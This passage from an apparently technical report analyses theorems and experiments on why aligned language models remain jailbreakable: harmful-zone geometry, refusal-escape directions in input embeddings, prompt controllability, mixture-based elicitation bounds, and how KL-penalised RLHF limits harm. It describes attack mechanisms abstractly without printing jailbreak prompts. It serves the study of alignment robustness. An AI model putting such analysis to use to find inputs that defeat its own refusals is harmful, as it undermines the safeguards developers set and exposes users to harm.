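Su and colleagues argue that h is large in practice because a harmful explanation is a long passage that can be worded in many ways, and the training text contains many such passages, while people have to write the safe alternatives by hand. Adding 900 safe explanations to the last row of the table would shrink the harmful zone to about half of the simplex.

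But training doesn't scatter models evenly over the simplex, which is why M is in the formula. Suppose that 51 of 101 explanations are harmful, and that every trained model gives at least 98 per cent of its probability to one fixed refusal. These models all lie in a corner that takes up 0.02¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁷⁰, of the simplex's volume, so M is at least 10¹⁷⁰. The lower bound is then far below zero and guarantees nothing. An M this large is not unusual in a hundred dimensions, because confining the models to a modest range in each dimension makes their density enormous. In general, if training always puts its models beyond the adversary's reach, M times the volume beyond reach is at least 1, and the exact version of the bound is never positive. Despite its title, Theorem 2 therefore does not rule out successful alignment. Su and colleagues are more careful in the text, where they say that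 jailbreaks are likely unless training concentrates its models in an "extremely safe area".

The normal approximation also makes the guarantee look stronger than it is. In the last row of the table, it would leave one part in 10⁹⁴ outside the harmful zone instead of one part in 10³⁸, and M multiplies this number. The proof also requires p to be below one half, and its last inequality can fail when a is negative, which happens when the harmful explanations are too small a share of the total.

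### How much the assumptions carry

Theorem 2 assumes that alignment training does not eliminate the harmful explanations learned in pretraining. If training did eliminate them, h would be zero and the harmful zone would be empty. Su and colleagues defend the assumption by citing experiments in which other researchers got harmful text from aligned models just by changing the decoding settings. They blame the explanations' survival on the usual training penalty for moving away from the base model, and propose a changed training objective. Wolf and colleagues likewise assume that training only reweights what the model learned in pretraining.

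The conclusion depends even more on the assumption about the adversary. The proof limits the adversary to moving the output by at most ε, but it also assumes that the adversary can always find a query that moves it that far in the right direction. It needs this assumption because it counts a model as jailbroken whenever its output lies within ε of the harmful zone. Su and colleagues do not derive this ability from how models respond to wording, whereas Wolf and colleagues at least derive a prompt's power from the evidence its sentences supply.

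The theorem's geometric argument is needed only when ε is very small. If distance is the sum of the changes in all the probabilities, a move of ε can shift ε/2 of probability from safe to harmful explanations. An adversary with ε = 2p, where p is the threshold for the harmful zone, can therefore push any model into that zone, even one that started with no harmful probability. For a threshold of 1 per cent, an ε of 0.02 is enough. The conclusion then follows directly from the assumption about ε, whatever training has done. For a smaller ε, the theorem shows that even a weak adversary can push most models into the harmful zone if training leaves them widely spread out. Whether real training does so is an empirical question that the theorem doesn't answer.

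### Changing the refusal without changing the meaning

Chen, Liu and Cao (2026), in *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable*, look for the weakness inside the network. A language model first turns each token of a prompt into a vector, a list of numbers, so the whole prompt becomes a table of numbers, X. One can change X by arbitrarily small amounts, although the result usually no longer corresponds to any text. Chen and colleagues ask whether a small change to the X of a refused request can move the model towards answering without changing the request's harmful meaning.

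They need two ingredients for this. One is a direction Y in the network's final internal state that separates answering from refusing. The other is U(X), the set of small input changes that affect the model's interpretation of the harmful meaning. They calculate how sensitive the answer-or-refuse signal is to every number in X, and then take away the part of this sensitivity that lies in U(X). What is left is a refusal-escape direction:

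R(X) = P( J(X)ᵀ Y )

J(X) is the matrix of derivatives of the final state with respect to the input, and P keeps only the component orthogonal to U(X).

Suppose a prompt had two coordinates, m for its meaning and s for its style, and the signal in favour of answering were −3m + 0.5s. Removing the sensitivity to meaning, −3, leaves the sensitivity to style, 0.5, so increasing s moves the model towards answering without changing the request's meaning. This escape direction would vanish only if the coefficient of s were zero. In general, the escape directions vanish at X exactly when J(X)ᵀY lies inside U(X) for every Y that separates answering from refusing, which means that only changes in harmful meaning affect the refusal.

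Chen and colleagues prove that every escape direction is the exact sum of contributions from five sources in the network. They follow U(X) forward through the network to get a set of meaning-carrying directions at each stage, then use these sets to state when a source vanishes.

| Source | What happens there | When the source vanishes |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | The network rescales each token's vector | Sensitivity that lies in the meaning-carrying directions after rescaling still lies in them when traced back to before it |
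| Residual wiring | The network adds a block's result to the block's input | The meaning-related sensitivity after the addition lies both in the directions from the input and in those from the added result |
| Terminal source | The final state is ready for choosing a token | The answer-or-refuse direction lies entirely in the meaning-carrying directions |
| Self-attention | The network combines information from different tokens | No comparable condition; training can adjust it flexibly |
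| Feed-forward layers | The network transforms each token's vector separately | No comparable condition; training can adjust them flexibly |

The conditions for normalisation, residual wiring and the terminal source are hard to meet because all the functions are also assumed to be real-analytic, an especially strict form of smoothness. If a real-analytic function is zero on any small patch, it is zero throughout the connected region around it. A condition that holds near harmful prompts must therefore hold across the whole region, including for benign prompts. If it fails anywhere in the region, inputs with a nonzero source lie arbitrarily close to every input.

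Even so, nonzero sources do not guarantee an escape direction, because their contributions can cancel. Self-attention and the feed-forward layers would have to cancel them near harmful prompts while also producing good answers to benign ones. Chen and colleagues formalise this safety-utility trade-off in their Theorem 1, which compares the correction these layers must supply near harmful prompts with what they must compute in a benign region to preserve the intended behaviour. If the two requirements are not identical as functions on the whole region, no single setting of the weights satisfies both exactly.

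Chen and colleagues prove a trade-off only between perfect cancellation and perfectly preserved behaviour, and a developer needs neither. A network could come very close to meeting both requirements. For comparison, no real-analytic function equals −1 on one interval and +1 on another, but tanh(10x) is within a hundred-millionth of −1 everywhere below x = −1 and of +1 everywhere above x = 1. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that practical defences may need only to suppress escape directions below some threshold, and that they have not proved for every model that the requirements differ.

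Their experiments cover five open models of 4 to 14 billion parameters from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3 families. For each model and each of five published attack methods, they collected 100 pairs of prompts, each with a request that the model refused and a modified version that it answered. They padded the shorter prompt with zero vectors to equalise the lengths, then moved in a straight line from the refused prompt to the answered one. Many outputs already counted as successful jailbreaks in the first half of the line, often within the first 5 per cent for the Qwen3 models and typically between 20 and 60 per cent for the Llama and Gemma models. The escape direction accounted for nearly all of the local movement towards answering, and the terminal source contributed most consistently.

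Those last findings depend heavily on how Chen and colleagues chose U. They set it equal to the direction in which the answer-or-refuse signal is most sensitive at the original request, so the escape direction there is zero by construction, as they state. After they add the zero vectors, U has no component at the new positions, so any sensitivity at those positions counts as an escape direction. Three of the five attack methods leave the original request intact. In those pairs, nearly all of the change happens at the added positions, and the escape direction accounts for it almost by definition. The experiments do show that added text affects whether these models refuse, but they don't independently measure whether the meaning stayed the same. Chen and colleagues leave it to future work to compare successful attacks with failed ones and to test whether suppressing the directions makes attacks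 fail.

### Which outputs a prompt can reach

*What's the Magic Word?* (Bhargava, Looi and colleagues, 2023) studies which outputs a prompt can produce at all, leaving refusals aside. It uses concepts from control theory, the branch of engineering that studies how to steer a system with a control signal. The system here is a language model that always picks the most probable next token. It starts from a fixed text x₀, and the control signal u is a prompt of at most k tokens placed before x₀. An output y is reachable from x₀ if some u makes the model continue x₀ with y. Prompts that write y in the model's place do not count.

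A model is "output controllable" if every string is reachable from every starting text. Nobody can test that, so Bhargava and colleagues define a statistical version over a collection of pairs, each made up of a starting text and an output. A model is k-ε controllable if the chance that a pair's output is unreachable from its starting text with k or fewer tokens is at most ε, which here is a failure rate.

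They took starting texts from Wikipedia articles and ran an automated search for prompts on three base models, Falcon-7b, Llama-7b and Falcon-40b. With at most ten tokens, they could make the model produce the token that came next in the article in at least 97 per cent of cases. For the 75 tokens the model had ranked most likely, the search succeeded at least 85 per cent of the time. Some tokens the model had ranked least likely became the most likely after a prompt of four tokens or fewer. These rates are lower bounds, because a prompt may exist even when the search fails to find one.

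The result for the least likely tokens bears on attenuation. Bhargava and colleagues conclude that a low initial probability does not guarantee that an output is unreachable by prompting, and they do not need to assume a mixture or an ill-behaved component. But their outputs are single tokens, while a harmful answer may run to hundreds, and one prompt has to work for all of them. Even if a prompt forces the first token of an answer, the model may still turn to a refusal instead of completing it.

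Results for single tokens cannot extend to every long output, because there are far more long responses than short prompts. A model that always picks the most probable token gives only one response to each prompt. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, prompts of up to ten tokens can reach at most about one in 10⁴⁷ of the possible twenty-token responses. But an attacker rarely needs one exact string, and any of the many wordings that Su and colleagues count would work.

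Bhargava and colleagues also prove a limit on what prompts can do. For a single self-attention head, a unit that combines information from different tokens, they derive a condition that every reachable output must meet. The condition depends on the singular values of the head's weight matrices, which measure how much a matrix can stretch a vector. An output that meets the condition may still be unreachable, and the result covers only one component, so it does not establish what a whole model can produce.

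### Arbitrary vectors and real text

Someone who runs a model on their own computer can feed it any vectors, including ones that correspond to no token, which makes far more outputs reachable. A function is surjective if every possible output has an input that produces it. In the common design that Chen and colleagues analyse, each block of the network is surjective as long as it is continuous.

A short argument shows that each block is surjective, meaning that every target T is the output of some input. A block replaces its input H with H + F(H). It normalises H before computing F, and normalised vectors have a limited length, so the length of F(H) never exceeds some fixed r. To output T, the block needs an input that satisfies H = T − F(H). The right-hand side always lies within r of T, so the function that takes H to T − F(H) maps the ball of radius r around T into itself. This function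 is continuous, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it leaves at least one point in the ball unmoved, and that point is the required input. Chaining the blocks together gives another surjective function, so every internal state before the final normalisation can be reached from some set of input vectors.

This argument doesn't depend on what the network has learned. It works for a model with random weights, or one that has never seen a word of Basque. It therefore applies equally to a behaviour that alignment training made rare and one that the model never acquired, because the person choosing the vectors can supply whatever the model lacks.

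The argument also requires control of every position, including the last, from which the network predicts the next token, but chat programs usually put a fixed marker there. Some tokens may also never score highest, whatever the network's internal state. If a token's output vector is an average of other tokens' vectors, its score can never be higher than all of theirs.

A real prompt can use only the vectors of actual tokens, which are tens of thousands of isolated points in a space with thousands of dimensions. The vectors that Brouwer's theorem provides need not be near any of them. The early successes in Chen and colleagues' experiments have the same problem, because a point 5 per cent of the way from one prompt to another is a blend of vectors that nobody can type. The experiments by Bhargava and colleagues avoid this by using real tokens, though they allow prompts that make no sense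 to a reader.

The table sets these results beside Wolf and colleagues' main theorem.

| Result | Main assumption | Adversary | Conclusion | Does it depend on alignment only reweighting? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf and colleagues, Theorem 1 | An ill-behaved component stays distinguishable and badly behaved | Writes a prompt as long as necessary | Some prompt brings the model's average score down to near the component's level | Yes, the component's starting weight must be above zero |
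| Su and colleagues, Theorem 2 | Harmful answers remain possible, and rewording can move the output by ε | Changes the query and keeps the concept | At least a certain share of trained models have a query that works, unless training concentrates them in a very safe area | Yes, without harmful answers the harmful zone is empty |
| Chen and colleagues, Theorem 1 | Real-analytic functions, and different requirements for harmful and benign prompts | Makes small changes to the input vectors | No weights cancel all escape directions exactly and preserve benign behaviour exactly | No, though a harmful answer must still be available for an escape to matter |
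| Bhargava and colleagues, experiments | None beyond the choice of models and texts | Puts up to ten real tokens before a fixed text | Most of the likely next tokens are reachable, and so are some of the least likely | No, the models had no alignment training |
| Surjectivity of the network's blocks | Continuous blocks that normalise their input | Sets every input vector freely | Every internal state before the final normalisation is reachable | No, it holds whatever the model has learned |

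## The objection that nonzero probability does not imply elicitability

Wolf and colleagues state their result in the published abstract for "any behavior that has a finite probability of being exhibited by the model", but Theorem 1 covers only behaviours that come from a persistent ill-behaved component. Critics object that the result depends almost entirely on the theorem's assumptions, and they are right that a nonzero probability is not enough to guarantee that a prompt can elicit the behaviour. The theorem is false without some of these assumptions, but dropping others only makes the required prompt longer.

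### A source that no prompt can change

A behaviour can have nonzero probability without being elicitable, as a simple counterexample invented for this report shows. Suppose a source produces each sentence independently of everything before it. With probability p the sentence is bad and scores −1, and otherwise it is good and scores +1. The average score is then 1 − 2p after every prompt. For p = 0.001 that is 0.998, whether the prompt is empty or a thousand sentences of abuse. Bad sentences appear about once in 1,000, and no prompt can make them more frequent.

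Theorem 1 is valid, so this source must fall outside it somehow. At first sight it does not. Each new sentence comes from a mixture of a bad writer with share p and a good writer with share 1 − p. But the theorem's mixture is over whole texts, so an always-bad component must account for entire texts in which every sentence is bad, and the source writes N bad sentences in a row with probability pᴺ. In a context of N sentences the mixture is

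P = pᴺ P₋ + (1 − pᴺ) P₊,

where P₋ writes only bad sentences and P₊ covers every text with at least one good sentence. The two components are easy to tell apart. After a run of bad sentences, P₋ writes another for certain, while P₊ does so with a probability just below p. Each bad sentence is thus worth slightly more than ln 1/p nats, which is 6.9 for p = 0.001 and well inside the range that Wolf and colleagues' experiments suggest for real models. With α = pᴺ and β = ln 1/p, the theorem's prompt length becomes

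N + ln(4/ε) / ln(1/p) sentences,

which is always more than the context can hold. If the context has room for 1,000 sentences, the starting weight is 10⁻³⁰⁰⁰ and the guaranteed prompt has 1,001 sentences. Wolf and colleagues note that one can replace the unlimited texts in their definitions with texts of the model's context length. The theorem then remains true of this source, but it promises nothing that anyone could use.

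Choosing a less extreme component does not help, because any component whose average score stays below zero must still produce bad sentences more than half the time in the long run. The share of this source's texts that are more than half bad shrinks exponentially with length, so over texts of unlimited length such a component must have zero weight. The theorem requires a component whose weight stays fixed as the text grows, and this source, with its constant chance of a bad sentence, has none.

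The two cases can be told apart by whether the KL divergence between the ill-behaved component's next sentence and the model's next sentence falls as the prompt gets longer. Wolf and colleagues prove that, under their conditions, this divergence has an upper bound that starts near ln 1/α and falls by about β with each sentence of a suitable prompt, until it is close to zero. For the memoryless source, the divergence stays at ln 1/p after any number of bad sentences. Someone who measured that source only without a prompt would find 6.9 nats and might infer a starting weight of one in 1,000, when the true figure is 10⁻³⁰⁰⁰. The starting value alone is therefore poor evidence for a persistent component.

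The natural reply is that language models, unlike this source, follow their context closely and learn from text by people with lasting habits. An author who is rude in the first sentence will probably still be rude in the fiftieth. This is a good reply for behaviours that a model learned as a manner of writing, but a poor one for isolated slips and for outputs whose probability comes only from Hewitt and colleagues' smoothing floor. That floor is part of every next-word prediction, much as the bad writer has a share in every sentence here.

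Sorting the training data into two groups is also not enough for the theorem. One group must average no higher than the model's overall average and the other no lower, but both averages can be positive, for example +0.90 and +0.96. Wolf and colleagues therefore have to assume a negative badness level (γ) in addition to the mixture.

They also try to find the mixture inside the network. In another appendix they split the network's final internal state into a part typical of bad text and a remainder, expand the exponential in the softmax as a power series, and assign the terms that involve only the bad part to an ill-behaved component. This splits a single next-token distribution, and the ill-behaved component's share would have to be recalculated after every token. The memoryless source has such a split too, with a share of p at every sentence, and no prompt affects its behaviour. The calculation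 therefore cannot establish that any component has a fixed weight over whole texts.

### A component that stops misbehaving

The badness condition requires the ill-behaved component to keep behaving badly whatever the prompt. Dropping this condition altogether breaks the theorem. For example, a model might have two components. One, with a weight of 0.2, opens each text with an insult and apologises in a recognisable style for the rest of the text. The other is always polite. Without a prompt, the model insults its reader in one text out of five. A prompt in the apologetic style raises the ill-behaved component's weight to almost 1, but that component then produces another apology. No prompt makes an insult more likely than it is without one.

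Hardly any source of text would satisfy the condition as written, since even people who post on a hateful forum would write a recipe civilly. But the proof uses the condition only for the prompt it constructs, which consists of the component's own text. It therefore requires only that hostile text tends to be followed by more hostile text, which is much more plausible.

This defence does not carry over to Wolf and colleagues' results on protective prompts and conversations. In those settings, the context also contains well-behaved text from the developer or the model itself, and the component must still behave badly given that text. If a protective prompt makes the component behave well, and later bad sentences do not reverse the change, those results fail even where Theorem 1 holds.

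A source can also be very easy to prompt without having any permanently bad component. Suppose a sentence is bad with probability 0.9 if it follows a bad sentence, and with probability 0.001 if it follows a good one or comes first. The probability of an unbroken run of bad sentences shrinks toward zero as the run gets longer, and is about 10⁻⁴⁹ for 1,000 sentences, so this source too cannot contain an always-bad component with a fixed positive weight. Yet a prompt of one bad sentence lowers the average score from +0.998 to −0.8. The theorem's conditions are sufficient for a working prompt to exist, but not necessary, so showing that a model violates them does not show that it is safe.

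### Evidence that dries up

Distinguishability requires ill-behaved sentences to keep supplying evidence, at a steady rate, about which component is producing the text. They may not do so, because language models learn from their context. After a hundred hostile sentences, even the well-behaved component may assign a high probability to another, so one more would add little evidence.

Wolf and colleagues' relaxed condition partly addresses this doubt by letting the evidence from the nth sentence fall to β/n^η nats, with η below 1. The earlier figures of 19 and 2,200 sentences for η = ½ come from a simple lower bound on the total evidence. Adding up the individual terms gives shorter prompts. The table uses β = 5 and ε = 0.1 and extends the calculation to exponents that Wolf and colleagues leave out.

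| Evidence from the nth sentence, in nats | Total after n sentences | Prompt for a weight of one in 66 million | Prompt for a weight of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5n | 5 sentences | 47 sentences |
| 5/√n | about 10√n | 8 sentences | about 580 sentences |
| 5/n | about 5 ln n | 43 sentences | about 10²⁰ sentences |
| 5/n² | never above 8.2 | none guaranteed | none guaranteed |

When the exponent η is below 1, the required prompt length grows as (ln 1/α)^(1/(1 − η)), so halving the distance between η and 1 squares the growth. When η is exactly 1, the total evidence still has no limit, but the length grows as a power of 1/α itself, so making a behaviour rarer seriously hinders the person writing the prompt. When η is above 1, the total evidence is finite. For example, if the nth sentence supplies 5/n² nats, no prompt can bring a component to even odds if its starting weight is below about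 one in 3,700.

The case in the last row of the table does not protect the developer. If bad text no longer distinguishes the components, they are predicting nearly the same next sentence, so the supposedly well-behaved component is misbehaving too. A standard argument from the theory of Bayesian prediction, which Wolf and colleagues' proof does not use, makes this precise without requiring the components to be distinguishable.

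Because the mixture contains P₋ with weight α, the model gives every text at least α times the probability that P₋ gives it. Over a text of N sentences, the total KL divergence of P₋ from the model is therefore at most ln 1/α. This total is a sum of N terms, one for each next sentence, and none of them is negative. At least one term must be as small as (ln 1/α)/N. Pinsker's inequality, which limits how far apart two distributions can be when their divergence is small, then limits the average gap between the model's score and the component's to √(2 ln(1/α)/N), for prompts of that length from P₋. So some prompt of fewer than N sentences brings the model's average score down to γ + ε or below, as long as

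N ≥ 2 ln(1/α) / ε².

For a starting weight of one in 66 million and ε = 0.1, this gives 3,600 sentences, about as many as in a novel. With ε = 0.5 it gives 144. For a starting weight of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and ε = 0.1, it gives about 46,000. Dropping distinguishability lengthens the guaranteed prompt, sometimes greatly, but the theorem still holds. The argument also works with a weaker badness condition, because the component only has to average γ or worse over its own texts at each length. But it does require a fixed weight. For the memoryless source, ln 1/α is N ln 1/p, which grows as fast as the text, so the text never becomes long enough to meet the bound.

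Distinguishability is therefore mainly an assumption about how hard the behaviour is to elicit. A defender who could weaken the evidence would gain a good deal in practice, even though some prompt would still work in principle.

### Scoring one sentence at a time

Theorem 1 scores only the first sentence of the response, and a bad first sentence may be a slip that the model corrects in the next. The mixture assumption answers this objection better than Wolf and colleagues' suggestion to score paragraphs instead. Once a prompt has raised the ill-behaved component's weight to w, that component generates the entire continuation with probability w, however long it is. With w = 0.999, it writes 999 in 1,000 responses from beginning to end. The prompt therefore doesn't need to be longer when whole responses are scored instead of first sentences.

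This holds only if the component's long responses also score badly. A component may be able to write hostile sentences indefinitely without being able to give correct instructions for anything dangerous. A bad first sentence is also weak evidence that a long harmful answer will follow. In the example where a bad sentence follows a bad one with probability 0.9, the first sentence after a bad prompt scores −0.8 on average, but the chance of twenty bad sentences in a row is only 12 per cent.

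The score also doesn't depend on the prompt. "Yes, that dose is safe" gets the same score whatever the dose, although it is harmful after some questions and harmless after others. Wolf and colleagues acknowledge that real scoring is harder than their framework assumes, since behaviours are difficult to define and scores can be ambiguous. It is easy to account for the prompt by scoring it together with the response. The proof relies only on scores lying between −1 and +1, so it still holds with a prompt of the same length, provided the ill-behaved component is bad under the new scores.

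### Whether anyone can find the prompt

A prompt that elicits the behaviour can exist and still be practically impossible to find. Suppose an ill-behaved component has a starting weight of 10⁻³⁹ and opens every text with the same secret sentence, which the well-behaved component writes only by chance, once in 10⁴² texts. Prompting with that sentence multiplies the odds in favour of the ill-behaved component by 10⁴², to 1,000 to 1, so that component almost completely controls the output. Someone who does not know the sentence would have to guess it or sample from the unprompted model, which would produce it about once in 10³⁹ texts.

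Wolf and colleagues reply that a separately trained stand-in can supply the prompts. How well a stand-in works depends on a difference between two divergences. If Q is the distribution of its text, then a sentence from Q supplies, on average,

KL(Q ‖ P₊) − KL(Q ‖ P₋) nats

of evidence for the ill-behaved component, where both divergences are averages per sentence over text from Q. Suppose the stand-in differs from the well-behaved component by 20 nats a sentence and from the ill-behaved one by 15. Each sentence is then worth 5 nats, and the prompt must be four times as long as it would be at 20. An imperfect stand-in therefore only lengthens the prompt, provided that the ill-behaved component also misbehaves after the stand-in's text. But if the stand-in's text is closer to the well-behaved component's, adding more of it makes the model behave better. For the component with the secret string,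 a stand-in that had learned only general hostility would be useless.

Wolf and colleagues made their stand-in by training a model on ill-behaved statements. Anyone who can train a model this way already has one that misbehaves without a special prompt. The construction becomes a threat when someone can train one model but only prompt another, and whether it works then depends on how alike the two models' ill-behaved components are. The theorem gives no reason to expect them to be alike, though they may well be if the models learned from much the same text.

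These points weaken the conclusion that attenuation "is not safe", because a prompt that would take longer than the age of the universe to find is no practical danger. They do not affect Theorem 1 itself, which does not cover how hard a prompt is to find.

### Prompts as evidence in a chat

A mixture over whole texts, including the user's part, suits a base model, which is trained on every token of a document. In chat training, developers usually compute the training signal on the responses alone. The trained model still assigns probabilities to prompts, so multiplying its predictions together always gives a distribution over whole conversations. But this training does not guarantee that the distribution contains a suitable component, or that the response depends on the prompt through Bayes' rule.

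The chat model's response to a prompt x can be written as a mixture in which the ill-behaved component has some weight w(x). In Wolf and colleagues' framework, the likelihood ratio of x determines that weight, but a chat model could in principle learn a different rule. If it kept w(x) at 0.001 for every prompt, it would be as unresponsive as the memoryless source. It could also learn a less extreme rule, under which hostile sentences in the user's turn count as evidence about the user but have little bearing on how the assistant should answer. The likelihood of the sentences is certainly not the only factor, since Wolf and colleagues themselves found that ill-behaved statements left a chat model well-behaved in one format but not in another.

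A defender of the theorem can answer that chat training starts from a base model that follows something like Bayes' rule, and changes it by only a limited amount. Suppose training divides the odds of a bad response by the same factor c after every prompt. The log-odds then fall by ln c, which the user can offset with (ln c)/β more sentences. If c is one million and β is 5, three more sentences are enough. A correction of fixed size therefore has the same effect as a smaller starting weight, even when training does not change the probabilities of prompts.

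The answer fails if the correction grows with the prompt. If each hostile sentence adds 5 nats to the log-odds of a bad response, and training has taught the model to subtract 5 nats for each such sentence, the log-odds stay the same however long the prompt is. The theorem does not rule out such a model, because it assumes that the model's response follows from a mixture with fixed weights, and a correction that offsets each hostile sentence violates that assumption.

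## The case that a strong enough correction at every prompt does bound harm

Wolf and colleagues' theorem covers models in which training reduces the weight of an ill-behaved component only once, before any prompt arrives. In the standard mathematical account of RLHF, training applies a correction separately to the responses to each prompt. If that correction is strong enough for every prompt, it limits how much harm any prompt can cause, as long as no prompt makes harm almost certain in the base model.

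### What a reward and a penalty produce

RLHF uses a reward model, a network trained on people's choices between pairs of responses. It gives each response y to a prompt x a number, r(x, y). Training then looks for the model π that does best, on average over prompts, at maximising

E[r(x, y)] − τ KL( π(· | x) ‖ π₀(· | x) ), with y drawn from π(· | x).

Here π₀ is the base model, and the penalty strength τ, which many papers write as β, sets how much extra reward is needed to justify a departure from π₀. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, explain that the penalty keeps the model close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate and stops it from giving the same high-scoring answer every time. In practice, π₀ is usually a model already trained on example responses, but the algebra is the same.

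The best possible solution is a tilt of the base model:

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/τ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the base model gives two responses equal probability, their rewards are 1 and 0, and τ is 0.5. The tilt multiplies the odds of the first response by e², or 7.4, so its probability rises from 50 to 88 per cent.

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, include a short proof. Rearranging the formula gives r(x, y) = τ ln(π*(y | x)/π₀(y | x)) + τ ln Z(x). Putting this into the objective turns it into

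τ ln Z(x) − τ KL( π(· | x) ‖ π*(· | x) ).

The first term does not depend on π. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the unique optimum.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the formula as Bayes' rule, with the base model as the starting belief and exp(r/τ) as the evidence. The developer controls this evidence through the reward, whereas in Wolf and colleagues' theorem the evidence comes from the prompt, so whoever writes the prompt controls it.

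With finite rewards, the factor exp(r/τ) is always positive, so the tilted model gives nonzero probability to exactly the same responses as the base model. Reducing any of these probabilities to zero would require an infinitely negative reward or a filter that removes unacceptable responses instead of reweighting them.

### Two bounds on the odds of harm

After the tilt, the odds of a harmful response to a prompt x are the sum of π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/τ) over the harmful responses y, divided by the same sum over the harmless ones.

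Let R be the reward range, the difference between the highest and lowest rewards for the prompt. Training lowers the odds of harm most if every harmful response has the lowest reward and every harmless response the highest. The ratio of the two exponential factors is then exp(−R/τ), so

odds of harm after training ≥ odds in the base model × exp(−R/τ).

The second bound needs an assumption about the quality of the reward. If every harmful response scores at least Δ below every harmless one, each harmful response's factor is at most exp(−Δ/τ) times any harmless response's factor, so

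odds of harm after training ≤ odds in the base model × exp(−Δ/τ).

The tilt lowers the behaviour's log-odds by at least Δ/τ and at most R/τ. Both bounds hold at every prompt, however long or strange. They don't require the model to be a mixture or the prompt to supply evidence at any particular rate.

For example, *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) analyses training with rewards between −1 and 1, so R = 2. With τ = 0.1, training can divide the odds of harm by at most e²⁰, or about 485 million.

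### Correcting once and correcting at every prompt

A hypothetical model illustrates the difference between the two kinds of correction. Its figures are invented and do not come from the papers discussed here. Before training, the model is an even mixture of a bad component, which does harm in 99 per cent of its responses, and a good component, which never does harm. Each bad sentence in the prompt adds 5 nats of evidence (β) for the bad component.

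One developer lowers the bad component's log-odds once, from 0 to −10. Another tilts the responses after every prompt, with Δ/τ equal to 10, and a third does the same with Δ/τ equal to 4. For simplicity, all harmful responses share one reward and all harmless responses share another, so R equals Δ. The table gives the probability of a harmful response.

| Bad sentences in the prompt | Before training | Lowered once by 10 | Tilt with Δ/τ = 10 | Tilt with Δ/τ = 4 |
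|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49.5% | 0.004% | 0.004% | 1.8% |
| 1 | 98.3% | 0.7% | 0.27% | 52% |
| 2 | 99.0% | 49.5% | 0.45% | 64% |
| 3 | 99.0% | 98.3% | 0.45% | 64% |
| 4 | 99.0% | 99.0% | 0.45% | 64% |

Without a prompt, the single correction and the stronger tilt give almost the same results. Four bad sentences undo the single correction, because they raise the component's log-odds from −10 to +10. The stronger tilt keeps harm near 0.45 per cent however many sentences the user adds. The weaker tilt also limits harm, but the limit is too high to be useful.

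The tilt works because it changes the bad component's behaviour as well as its weight. Bad sentences can still make that component dominate the response, but after the stronger tilt it does harm only 0.45 per cent of the time. If harmful responses score −1 and harmless ones +1, its average score is about +0.99, which no longer meets the badness condition in Wolf and colleagues' theorem. After the weaker tilt its average score is −0.29, which still meets it.

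The earlier argument that a user can offset any fixed correction with a few more sentences relies on the log-odds of a bad response continuing to rise. In this example, the log-odds of the bad component rise without limit, but the log-odds of harm level off at ln 99, or 4.6, because even the bad component gives a harmless response one time in a hundred. Subtracting the correction of 10 leaves log-odds of −5.4, which correspond to the 0.45 per cent probability in the table.

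The guarantee therefore depends heavily on how close the base model can get to always doing harm. If the bad component does harm 99.9 per cent of the time, the stronger tilt allows harm 4.3 per cent of the time. At 99.99 per cent it allows 31 per cent, and at 99.999 per cent it allows 82 per cent. If the component always does harm, the tilt and the single correction give identical results, and four bad sentences defeat both. Each additional nine in the base model's worst rate of harm raises the Δ/τ needed for the same protection by 2.3. The tilt formula does not guarantee that a real base model's rate of harm has a ceiling below 100 per cent, and a user can look for the prompt that brings it closest to that.

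### A test that separates the two

In the example, the gap between the base model's log-odds of harm and the aligned model's starts at 10.0 with the single correction, then falls to 9.1, 4.6, 0.5 and 0.005 over the first four bad sentences. With the stronger tilt, the gap stays at exactly 10 as bad sentences accumulate.

After a long enough bad prompt, the base model and the once-corrected model both behave like the same bad component, so the gap between their harm rates vanishes. The tilt subtracts the same amount from whatever the base model would do, so the gap stays constant. A vanishing gap in a real model is evidence that Wolf and colleagues' theorem describes it, and a constant gap is evidence for a correction at every prompt. Which pattern real models follow is an empirical question.

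A constant gap doesn't show that a model is safe. If the bad component always does harm, the gap is constant under either method while harm approaches certainty. If it almost always does harm, the gap may close only after more sentences than a tester has tried. The test therefore needs long prompts, and the tester has to report the base model's rate of harm along with the gap. The gap is also harder to measure precisely when harm is nearly certain, because a rise from 99 to 99.9 per cent adds 2.3 nats to the log-odds but changes fewer than one response in a hundred.

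### How large the correction can be

A Δ/τ of 10 is plausible in theory. Reward models usually rest on the Bradley–Terry model of preferences, in which the difference between two responses' rewards is the log-odds that a person prefers the first to the second. If people prefer a harmless response to a harmful one 73 per cent of the time, the difference is 1, so Δ/τ is 10 when τ = 0.1. If they prefer it 99 per cent of the time, the difference is 4.6 and Δ/τ is 46 at the same τ.

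Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues consider the extreme case, in which people always prefer one response to another. The Bradley–Terry model then requires an infinite difference in reward, and the tilt gives the losing response a probability of zero, however large the penalty's weight τ is. A small sample can produce the same result by chance. Suppose four people in five prefer the first response and a developer asks three people at random. All three will prefer the first response 51 per cent of the time, and the data will then look as if everyone does.

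The problem is worst for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced. DPO trains the language model directly on the preference pairs, without first fitting a reward model. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that in ordinary RLHF the reward model fits the data imperfectly and therefore gives finite rewards, so the penalty still has some effect. They simulated a choice among three responses, in which the first had beaten the other two and the second had beaten the third. DPO converged on always giving the first response at every penalty strength they tried.

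Their alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), sets a response's reward to the probability that it is preferred to another response chosen at random. This probability lies between 0 and 1, so R is at most 1, and training can lower the odds of a response by a factor of at most e^(1/τ). If two responses start equally likely and one is always preferred, the optimum gives the preferred response a probability of 62 per cent at τ = 1 and 99.3 per cent at τ = 0.1.

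The zero probabilities in this analysis exist only in the ideal solution. A softmax network never reaches them, so DPO doesn't remove harmful responses entirely. It also pushes good responses towards zero if they happened to lose every comparison in the data.

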